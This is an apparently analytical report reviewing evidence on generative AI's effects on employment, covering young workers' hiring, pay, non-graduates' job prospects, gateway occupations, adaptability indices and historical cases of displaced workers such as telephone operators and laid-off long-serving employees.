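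The 19% is the gap between young workers' employment in more and less exposed jobs, though people often misquote it as the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and total employment in the age group fell by only 2%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them, as separations there fell at least as much as elsewhere. The age group is less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in its employment barely changes the overall total.

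Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where Claude mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps someone do it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. This difference is the strongest sign that AI is involved, since higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

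To check other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between them.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
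| All three together | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make little difference in this test, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices. In a Census Bureau working paper summarised by Meng and Chen, Tucker found a 12.4% relative decline among workers aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

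Researchers still disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work explains much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result in the payroll data.

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and what remains after all three adjustments is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether to adjust for education is a matter of judgement. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. But AI is good at what universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. A careful estimate of the gap in this comparison is 8% to 18%, not all of which should be attributed to AI.

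Pandemic over-hiring is easier to see in the data. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and had happened by November 2022. The other 17 came later and are hard to explain as a correction. The result also holds when technology firms are excluded. But a comparison starting in mid-2020 would nearly double the apparent damage, so the starting date of any such claim is worth checking.

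A bigger doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. They are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the true gap could be zero. The two sources show similar gaps, of 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The evidence is therefore much stronger for office industries than for the whole economy.

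### Evidence from Canada and France

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency, published in the autumn and covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. This suggests a cause that affects young workers in general.

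The Bank of Canada found that, since 2019, unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in jobs highly exposed to AI than in others, while the rate at which people lose or leave jobs has stayed about equal. That period includes the pandemic and the recovery.

French evidence is closer to the American evidence. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Earlier that year, Genre and Parpais reported on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms. Two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees were already using generative AI, and the surveyed firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury concluded that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because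 too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

Measures of exposure show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. To find out, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accountancy, customer support and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to monthly official records of pay and hours, then compared workplaces that encourage the use of chatbots with those that don't.

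Employment of early-career workers fell in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out a loss of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of staff, which was about 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, so AI use could account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of a national fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

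This is the strongest evidence that something other than AI is holding back junior hiring, though it has gaps. About 40% of workers at the comparison workplaces had used chatbots too. An employer that stops recruiting because it expects AI to do the work later would count as a non-adopter. And the records end in December 2024, before firms could hand long tasks to AI agents.

US studies that compare firms contradict each other. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, whose study AI World summarises, used résumés and job adverts covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its work. Junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, the expense-management company Ramp and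 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs found that firms that adopted AI intensively increased both their total and early-career headcount by 10% to 12% compared with similar firms that adopted it slowly.

Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum replied that growing firms may start paying for AI and many other things at the same time, so the data can't show whether AI led to the hiring. Their own measure has a similar weakness, since a firm that hires AI integrators may already be reorganising in favour of senior staff. Even if heavy adopters grew because of AI, they may have taken customers from their rivals. If an adopter grows from 100 employees to 110 while its competitor shrinks from 100 to 90, the adopter's growth looks like proof that AI creates jobs, but total employment in the industry hasn't changed.

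### How large a loss could "no effect" hide?

Several American studies that include workers of all ages find no clear difference between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs. A study can find no difference because its data are too imprecise to detect one, though companies can cite the result as evidence that AI has done no harm. In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Meng and Chen calculated the largest loss consistent with these results.

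They started from surveys in which American workers used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Each hour spent with AI therefore saved a little over a third of an hour. Meng and Chen then assumed that employment falls in proportion to the use of AI:

percentage fall in an occupation's employment ≈ q × percentage of its hours worked with AI

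If employers had used all the time saved to cut jobs, q would be about 0.36, so an occupation that used AI for 20% of its hours would have lost about 7% of its jobs.

Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by Yale's Budget Lab, using the US household survey from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment had grown about 1% more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the margin of error ran from 5% less to nearly 8% more. The lower end corresponds to a q of 0.39. The data exclude larger losses, but not the case in which all the hours saved turned into lost jobs. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, gave an upper limit for q of 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35.

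If all the time AI saves became lost jobs, employment across the economy would fall by about 2%, or more than 3 million jobs. That is twice the estimated shortfall of 1.5 million office jobs, so a finding of no effect doesn't refute that estimate. Meng and Chen's limits depend on strong assumptions, including that AI hours rise in proportion to observed exposure and that every occupation responds equally. They also only narrowly failed to rule out the full loss. One variant had ruled it out until they increased the number of simulations from 499 to almost 2 million.

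Unemployment comparisons are even weaker evidence. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers relative to unexposed ones since ChatGPT's release, and estimate that they could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. That is enough to detect a white-collar recession that raised the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. Gradual job losses are harder to detect, because people find other work or stop looking. Meng and Chen estimate that, on average, only about 2.8% of the workers displaced so far would be counted as unemployed at any one time. At that rate, AI would have to displace about 36% of the exposed group to raise its unemployment by 1 point (1 ÷ 0.028). McCrory's July 2026 argument from unemployment therefore rules out sudden mass layoffs but very little else.

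Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 start jobs in occupations exposed to AI has averaged 14% below its 2022 level since ChatGPT's release. The fall is barely statistically significant, and they found no such drop among older workers.

The Danish results are more precise, but they don't rule out harm either. Meng and Chen calculate that about a third of the time chatbots saved could have turned into lost early-career jobs without Humlum and Vestergaard detecting it.

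### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with more than 155 million jobs. Such counts depend on employers' explanations of their own decisions, though newspapers like them because they seem to need no comparison group. A firm with falling sales may attribute layoffs to AI because that sounds better to investors, while another may not mention AI in order to avoid a dispute with its staff.

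The count also omits reduced hiring, which seems to be the main way AI affects employment. A firm that leaves 50 junior posts empty announces no layoffs. So the number of jobs AI has removed could be higher or lower than 208,000, and the count may rise only because more employers mention AI. Comparing layoff records across occupations could still help. Hyman and colleagues did this with unemployment insurance claims in California and found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

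Workers' own reports, such as those in Jeffrey Dixon's YouGov survey, are weak evidence for similar reasons. People who lose a job don't always know why, and applicants who hear nothing back cannot tell whether the job went to software or to another candidate. Workers may also misjudge AI's benefits. In Denmark, people who reported that chatbots saved them more than an hour a day had no faster earnings growth than anybody else. When asked, 97.7% of Danish chatbot users and 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not changed their pay. These answers are useful mainly because they match the official records.

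### What the studies show about pay

Researchers have studied pay less than headcount and have mostly found small differences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. A firm that stops hiring juniors raises its average pay, which could hide cuts in starting salaries, so they also looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new recruits. Stayers' pay, after inflation, grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, while starting pay for young recruits showed no clear link with exposure. But base pay excludes bonuses, commission and overtime, which matter most in some of the exposed occupations. Employers are also slow to cut wages, so pay may react later than hiring.

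Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an average effect on Danish chatbot users' earnings of more than 2% in either direction. The small group of chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, and tended to move into better-paid work. Ambitious workers may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs, although users were no more mobile than non-users before ChatGPT.

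*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by Apollo's economists, reports a 6.7-point gap in wage growth, based on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and Anthropic's usage data. Its method removes fixed differences between occupations and anything that affects all of them in the same year. It can't remove the effect of a pay rise specific to low-exposure work, such as one caused by restaurants competing for scarce staff, and it follows occupations instead of people. The ADP records show a much smaller effect, and they are better suited to detecting pay cuts because they follow individual workers.

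Neither source captures the loss to the clerk whose pay fell from $62,000 to $40,000. In a comparison of occupations, that clerk moves from the exposed group to the comparison group, as a warehouse worker on ordinary pay, and the pay of the remaining clerks might not change. Humlum and Vestergaard come closest to a proper test, because they can follow people who had jobs before chatbots arrived, even if those people later left their employer. At least up to the end of 2024, these workers' hours changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI than at those that didn't.

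## Checking how workers without a degree are faring

The clearest signs of an AI effect come from office jobs that young graduates used to get. Workers without a degree have fewer well-paid alternatives, but by one measure they have their best job market in decades. An analyst needs to check whether these workers can still get good jobs, and whether people in low-paid work can still move up into them.

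### The case for a blue-collar boom

In September 2026 the Burning Glass Institute compared unemployment among people aged 22 to 34, with and without degrees, with each group's own rates since 2003. A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that unemployment among those without a degree had rarely been lower. Among graduates, it had been higher only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession. For most of the past two decades, the two groups' unemployment rates had risen and fallen together. Levanon, the institute's chief economist, found that the more physical and in-person an occupation was, the lower its unemployment tended to be relative to its own past rates.

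Much of this is due to the supply of workers. Skilled tradespeople are retiring and immigration has fallen, while the number of people with bachelor's degrees is growing just as AI takes over some of the work that firms used to give to new graduates. Data centres add to demand for electricians, although other kinds of construction have shrunk.

A group's unemployment can be low compared with its own past and still be higher than another group's. Suppose non-graduates' unemployment has ranged from 4% to 14% and is now 5%, while graduates' has ranged from 1.5% to 5% and is now 4%. Non-graduates are near their lowest rate and graduates near their highest, but non-graduates are still more likely to be out of work. The real figures follow this pattern. In the year to July 2026, unemployment among people aged 25 to 54 averaged 4.7% for those with only a high-school diploma, 3.6% for those with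 some college and 2.7% for those with a degree.

These rates leave out people who are neither working nor looking for work. Among younger people, that group includes nearly a quarter of those with only a diploma and about one in seven graduates. If both groups had an unemployment rate of 5%, about 71 of every 100 young people with only a diploma would have a job, compared with 81 of every 100 young graduates.

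Some of the improvement may also come from people who stopped looking for work. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that non-graduates aged 22 to 25 had been disproportionately likely to do so over the previous year. The share of each group that has a job would show how much of the improvement comes from hiring.

The unemployment gap between young graduates and young people with only a high school diploma also began narrowing before generative AI. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reported by HR Dive, found that the gap had shrunk slowly since 2008, apart from a brief interruption in the pandemic, and was 2.5 percentage points in July 2025. InContext likewise concluded that the timing does not fit AI as the cause. Non-graduates' relative gains are therefore poor evidence that AI has helped them.

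### Are the new jobs any good?

Dustin Guastella, who directs operations for a Teamsters union branch in Philadelphia, rejected talk of a boom in UnHerd (2026). Guastella pointed out that non-graduates still have higher unemployment, that more than a third of the jobs added in August were in low-paid sectors such as food service, and that graduates earn 62% more a week. Skilled trades were the exception, with pay up 30% in four years, but Guastella expects that to fade once retirements and data-centre investment slow down.

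The first objection is correct, but Levanon's analysis doesn't contradict it. The second relies on a single month, in which restaurants and bars added 59,000 of the 162,000 new jobs. Payrolls are volatile, and three months later they fell. Pay is a better test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) reports pay for full-time workers in the third quarter. Prices rose 3.5% over the same year.

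| Occupation group | Change in full-time workers | Median weekly pay | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | +4.0% | $1,027 | +7.9% |
| Construction and extraction | −7.5% | $1,172 | +5.1% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.2% | $1,011 | +3.5% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | −1.4% | $1,249 | +3.4% |
| Transportation and material moving | +3.1% | $936 | +2.7% |
| Service | −0.7% | $811 | +2.0% |
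| All occupations | −0.3% | $1,232 | +1.5% |

The evidence for a boom is strongest for factory workers, whose numbers and real pay both rose. In construction, pay beat inflation but there were 509,000 fewer full-time workers. If those who left were mostly lower-paid labourers, median pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise. Repair workers' pay only just kept up with prices. Guastella's 30% would require rises of almost 7% a year, but electricians got 1.3% in the year to May 2025, so the figure can't describe every trade in every year.

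These are survey estimates, and the Bureau revises the population figures behind the counts every January, so a change of a few percent in a single occupation group may be noise. The table excludes part-time workers, who are common in restaurants.

The figures by education are bleaker. Full-time workers aged 25 and over with only a high-school diploma earned a median of $993 a week, up from $980 a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The median for college graduates rose from $1,747 to $1,752. After inflation, pay fell by about 2% for workers with only a diploma and about 3% for college graduates. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed from 78% to 76%, but only because college graduates lost more. Workers who never finished high school gained nearly 2% after inflation.

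Unlike these medians, the Atlanta Fed's tracker, published as FRED's *12-Month Moving Average of Unweighted Median Hourly Wage Growth* (2026), compares the same person's pay a year apart. It shows high-school graduates' hourly pay rising by 3.8% in the year to March 2026. People who stay in work tend to earn more as they gain experience, while each year's median also includes new entrants on low pay. The tracker is therefore a better guide to what happened to people who kept working, and the median is a better guide to what the job market now offers.

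Many workers without a degree still have well-paid jobs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings by educational attainment* (2026), the top quarter of full-time workers with only a high school diploma earned at least $1,439 a week from April to June, while the bottom quarter of college graduates earned less than $1,212. Between a quarter and a half of workers with only a diploma earn more than Gallup's pay line, which works out at $1,220 a week, compared with almost three-quarters of graduates.

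Workers without a degree lost the most access to good jobs before generative AI existed. *Skilled Workers Are Finally Gaining Ground* (2026), from the nonprofit Opportunity@Work, estimates that they lost access to 7.4 million good jobs between 2000 and 2020 and have since regained 783,000, or about a tenth. Opportunity@Work campaigns for employers to drop degree requirements, and it credits that change for the recovery. Even so, the recent gain counts against the idea that good jobs for these workers are now disappearing across the economy.

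Office work is a more likely place to find losses. The number of women working full time in office support fell by 450,000, while the number of men rose slightly. Over the same year, the number of women working full time in production, transport and material moving rose by 384,000. Women's median pay was $989 a week in office support and $825 in the other group, a difference of about $8,500 a year. These figures are consistent with clerks moving into warehouse jobs, but the survey doesn't show whether the same women moved from one group to the other, or whether AI had anything to do with it.

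### Gateway jobs

A job can matter for where it leads as well as what it pays. *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs* (Heck, Muro and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and Opportunity@Work, sorts occupations into three types based on pay, records of workers' moves and similarities in skills. Origin occupations are low-paid and easy to enter. Gateway occupations pay more and use skills that also apply in both worse-paid and better-paid work. Destination occupations are the well-paid jobs where upward moves commonly end.

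Customer service is a gateway occupation. Cashiers, bank tellers and receptionists can become customer service representatives without a degree. The work teaches them to speak clearly, solve problems and persuade people, which helps them get better-paid jobs as human resources assistants or wholesale sales representatives. Customer service pays less than the national median, so an analyst who defined good jobs as those paying at least the median would not count it. But if AI replaced these representatives, cashiers would lose a route to better pay without losing their own jobs.

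About 60 million Americans work in gateway occupations, and 62% of them have no degree. Heck and colleagues then applied Anthropic's measure of observed exposure:

- About 15.6 million workers without a degree, roughly a fifth of the total, are in highly exposed occupations.
- Nearly 11 million of them work in gateway occupations, and almost 8 million of those are in just six occupations.
- Only 51% of the routes between gateway and destination occupations are not highly exposed.

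These figures neither count nor forecast job losses. Heck and colleagues write that AI could improve some gateway jobs, for example by helping computer support specialists learn faster, which might make better-paid work easier to reach. But in its own press release, Opportunity@Work refers to "up to 11 million" gateway jobs exposed to job losses, a stronger claim than the study supports.

The cut-off is also relative. "Highly exposed" means the top quarter of occupations, so just as many would qualify if AI did very little in any of them. The 51% is a share of routes, regardless of how many workers use each one. If most workers move up through a handful of popular routes, the share of upward moves at risk could be much higher or lower than half.

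A gateway job can also survive but stop preparing workers for better jobs. In *Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, Heck (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that a representative who supervises an AI system instead of taking calls may never learn to calm an angry customer, and might discover this only years later when applying for the next job. Heck estimates that a forty-year career contains about 80,000 working hours, six times the hours a pupil spends in school, so a change in what work teaches could have large effects. The argument is plausible, but Heck offers no data showing that this loss of learning has happened in customer service.

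### Who could cope with losing a job

Exposure to AI matters more for people who would struggle to find comparable work. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, built an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations that cover 96% of the US workforce. It has four parts:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt.
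- **Skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations.
- **Location:** how densely packed with jobs the places are where its workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills score gives more weight to occupations that employ many people or that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow:

skill transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + growth))

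Suppose a clerk could move into only two occupations. One has 1 million jobs, a similarity of 0.9 and a projected decline of 10%, and the other has 3 million jobs, a similarity of 0.6 and projected growth of 10%. The score is the average similarity, weighted by the projected 0.9 million and 3.3 million jobs, or (0.9 × 0.9 + 3.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 3.3), which is about 0.66. Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the occupations from 0 to 100. Secretaries score 14, so the average secretary is better placed than only 14% of American workers.

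Most workers in jobs highly exposed to AI are well placed to adapt if they lose them. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as financial analysts, who score 99. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity, including 2.5 million general office clerks. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. Insurance claims clerks score 30, just above the cut-off for that group, so a policy that used the cut-off would miss the clerk who went to the warehouse.

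Heck and colleagues count 3.5 million American workers without a degree who have high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt, about two-thirds of all Americans in that position. This implies a total of about 5.2 million, which is lower than Manning and Aguirre's 6.1 million, probably because Heck and colleagues' measure of exposure reflects how people use Claude as well as what AI could do.

The index is better at showing who could get through a spell without work than who would find a good job afterwards. Savings let people search for longer, but Manning and Aguirre cite research in which severance pay worth two months' earnings did not significantly raise later wages. The evidence linking transferable skills to later pay is firmer, but the link is modest. A rise of 10 percentage points in transferability goes with earnings losses that are 1% to 4% smaller. The index also draws on cases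 where few people lost their jobs at once. If AI displaced clerks across many industries at the same time, they would compete for the same jobs, and a high score would be a weaker sign that a worker could adapt.

### When beginners stop learning from the best

Skills may be lost even if the number of junior jobs stays stable. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice learns by working beside an expert and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Because each expert employs more than one novice, the skills of the best experts spread, and this spread drives the economy's growth.

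When machines take over some of the beginners' tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The best experts let some go, and those novices find places with less skilled experts who could not previously afford to hire. Output jumps, because machines are faster than novices and more experts are now producing. But some novices now learn from worse teachers, and later become worse teachers themselves. The result is:

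output with automation ÷ output without = (m ÷ h)^Δ × (1 − Δ ÷ n)^−(1 − θ) × (1 − Δ ÷ n)^(θ × t)

Here m ÷ h is how much more productive machines are than novices, Δ is the amount of work newly automated, and n is the number of novices each expert had before. θ describes how far the best experts stand above the rest, and t counts generations since the change. The first two terms are the immediate gain, and the third is the loss that builds up. In Ide's illustration, machines are twice as productive, each expert goes from 1.7 novices to 1.2, and θ is 0.5. If output would have been 100 without automation at the start, it develops as follows:

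| Generations since automation | Output without it | Output with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 | +68% |
| 1 | 130 | 184 | +41% |
| 2 | 170 | 202 | +19% |
| 3 | 222 | 221 | 0% |
| 4 | 289 | 242 | −16% |

Every novice has a job throughout, so neither the unemployment rate nor a count of entry-level jobs would reveal the problem. GDP would look excellent for three generations. Novices would pay to keep a place with the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future earnings and can't accept a wage below zero. The experts therefore ignore part of the value of their teaching, and automate more than is good for the economy if people care enough about future incomes.

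The slowdown reverses if AI lets the best experts run so many more projects that they take on more beginners overall, or if it creates enough new tasks for beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior hiring looks more like displacement, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on where the displaced beginners go. The model makes the extreme assumption that novices copy their teacher's skill exactly, though Ide relaxes it in extensions. Ide's examples come from banking, law and medicine, where most beginners have degrees, but the mechanism would apply equally to an apprentice electrician or a junior claims handler. Researchers could look for it by recording which firms beginners join as well as how many find work.

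### Measuring moves between pay bands

To test whether people can still move up to higher pay, an analyst needs to follow the same workers and record what each one earns at the start and end. The table compares two invented groups of 1,000 workers without a degree, one followed for five years before AI spread and the other for five years afterwards. Each group starts with 600 people earning less than the national median of $50,980, 250 earning between that and Gallup's line of $63,450, and 150 earning more. In each cell, the first number is for the earlier group and the second is for the later one.

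| Started in | Ended low | Ended middle | Ended high | Ended without work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (600) | 450 / 505 | 90 / 45 | 20 / 10 | 40 / 40 |
| Middle (250) | 40 / 80 | 150 / 140 | 50 / 20 | 10 / 10 |
| High (150) | 10 / 25 | 15 / 20 | 120 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Total | 500 / 610 | 255 / 205 | 190 / 130 | 55 / 55 |

The same number of people ended up without work in both groups. But the share of low and middle earners who moved up at least one band fell from 19% (160 of 850) to 9% (75 of 850). The share of middle and high earners who stayed in work but dropped at least one band rose from 16% (65 of 400) to 31% (125 of 400).

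At the end, 335 people in the later group are above the median, compared with 445 in the earlier group. Half of that difference comes from 55 more people falling below the median, and half from 55 fewer people rising above it. A survey of displaced workers would miss the second 55 because they never lost a job.

The comparison works only if the pay bands rise with prices. The two groups also need to be of similar age, because young workers' pay tends to rise with experience. The table has to include people without work, or a period in which many low earners gave up looking for work would seem better than it was.

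This is harder with real data. Opportunity@Work studied 130 million job changes between 2015 and 2024, using an annual supplement to the official household survey. Data on that scale can reveal common routes between occupations, but they don't show pay cuts within the same job, and they combine one-year moves by different people instead of following each person's career. Heck and colleagues count more than 23 million workers without a degree who moved towards higher-paid work in ten years, which is only about 3% of such workers in an average year. A sharp fall in upward moves would therefore be hard to see in a small sample.

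Employers' own mobility figures need the same care. Opportunity@Work reports that, of the workers without a degree who started new jobs in its network in the latest year, 52% moved up. That share excludes applicants who were turned away, and it means little without the share for similar workers at other employers.

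## Following displaced workers over time

Job counts don't show what happened to the people who used to hold those jobs, so researchers use records that follow the same people over time, such as tax or social security files. Records from earlier economic shocks cover enough years to test whether healthy totals have hidden lasting losses before.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, compared the text of patents with job descriptions to find out when new technology could take over an occupation's tasks. Average pay in the affected occupations fell modestly. The fall was much larger when they followed individual workers through U.S. Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016, because averages also shift when the mix of workers changes.

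Technology that helped people do their jobs raised total wages in the affected occupations because employers hired more people, while average pay hardly changed. Newcomers earned more, but people who already had the jobs earned less, especially if they were older or better paid than their peers. Other workers in the same industries, whose own tasks the technology did not affect, gained from both kinds of innovation. An industry's total can therefore reflect real gains even when some of its experienced workers earn less.

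### The telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young women. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next 20 years, AT&T installed dial equipment one city at a time, in exchanges serving more than half of the US network, and customers began connecting their own calls.

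Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find out when cities switched to dial telephones. They focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. This immediately eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired. Because turnover was high, the switch may have removed a possible first job for 10% to 15% of the women in some cohorts.

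The employment rate of later cohorts of young women did not fall in cities that switched, because more of them became typists and secretaries or took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as employers finding new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Great Depression had hit hard.

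The employment rate alone is weaker evidence of this recovery than it seems. In the 2022 version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the switch cut the share of young women who were operators by 0.66 percentage points and raised the share employed by 0.04 points. The second estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so every lost operator job could have left one more young woman without work. The growth in secretarial and restaurant jobs is better evidence that most of the women affected found other work.

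The operators themselves were harder to trace, since many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to link women from one census to the next. They matched each operator with working women of similar age, marital status and background in the same neighbourhood. Using the same kind of subtraction as Fairlie and Wu, they then compared the gap between operators and these women in cities that switched with the gap in cities that didn't.

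Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as operators, a fall of about a third. They were also about 4 points less likely to have any job, and those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely. Those who were still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in. The pay figure is based on typical pay in each occupation in 1940, the first year the census asked about income, so it doesn't include pay cuts within an occupation.

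These average effects are modest partly because many women at the time would have stopped work when they married anyway. A 1933 US Women's Bureau report, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, surveyed 78 operators in two cities a year after they lost their jobs. The telephone company had re-employed 18 of them, and 33 had found work in other industries. The remaining 27, about a third, had neither kind of job. Employment figures for young women in 1940 would not have shown this harm.

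### Long-serving workers after mass layoffs

The evidence on operators comes from censuses ten years apart, which can't show how a person's earnings changed in between. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) uses quarterly earnings for a sample of Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986. It covers 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 after at least six years there, and 14,028 who stayed. It counts a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

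They modelled each worker's earnings in each quarter as a sum:

earnings = the worker's usual level + the general trend + the effect of age and sex + δₖ + chance

Here δₖ is the effect of job loss k quarters after the layoff, with k negative for quarters before it. A second version also let each worker's earnings grow at a different rate, in case firms tended to dismiss people whose pay was already rising slowly.

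In the long run, workers who left shrinking firms earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Their earnings began to fall up to three or four years before they left, so a comparison with the last wage before a layoff understates the loss. If overtime cuts had already reduced the insurance clerk's pay from $62,000 to $58,000, a survey that compared the clerk's last salary with the $40,000 warehouse wage would record a loss of $18,000 instead of $22,000.

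Workers outside manufacturing lost earnings too, and even people who found new jobs in similar firms lost a lot. But the 25% applies only to workers who had some earnings every year. About a fifth of the long-serving workers who left their firms never had earnings in Pennsylvania again. Some of them had retired, moved away or become self-employed. Counting them all as earning nothing would therefore exaggerate the loss, but leaving them out misses people who never found another job. Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment in the 1980s, which probably made the losses larger than they would be in a healthier economy.

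Evidence from Germany supports that suspicion. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022), in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, used social security records for West German men who had held their jobs for at least three years. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff during a recession earned about 15% less for at least 15 years, about twice the loss in good times. At first, part of the loss came from being out of work, but later it came mostly from lower wages. Low-paid workers lost a larger share of their earnings.

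A 15% loss on the clerk's $62,000 is $9,300 a year, or $139,500 over 15 years. Unemployment insurance replaced only about a quarter of the earnings that German workers lost, because it stops when someone finds a job, even a badly paid one. Expanding it, as Anthropic proposes for high unemployment, would therefore leave most of a loss like this uncovered, and wage insurance is better suited to the problem.

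US unemployment of 4.0% suggests that someone displaced in late 2026 would lose less than in these recession estimates, but the low hires rate suggests a larger loss. In the published version of their paper, Schmieder and colleagues report that losses grow the longer people are out of work. Finding a job takes longer when employers are hiring few people, even if few are unemployed.

### How much of the loss comes from technology

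Most of the fall in displaced German workers' wages came from moving to employers that pay similar workers less, which fits the idea that workers lose a rent along with their job. American evidence supports this idea less. *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) found that lost employer pay premiums explained only 17% of the earnings losses of people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession. Much of the rest could be the value of experience with the old employer, which isn't a rent.

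Technology can make workers' old skills less valuable even when it didn't cause their layoff. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job adverts from 2007 to 2017 to measure how quickly demand for computer and software skills had grown in each occupation, and compared this with the earnings of people who had lost jobs in that occupation. Earnings losses were largest where requirements had changed fastest, driven by people who had to switch occupation.

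Suppose two office workers lose their jobs when their employers close. The duties of the first worker's occupation have barely changed, so that worker can do the jobs now advertised. The second finds that jobs with their old title now require software they have never used, and takes a lower-paid job that needs only their older skills. Technology didn't cause either worker to lose their job, but it increased the second worker's loss of earnings.

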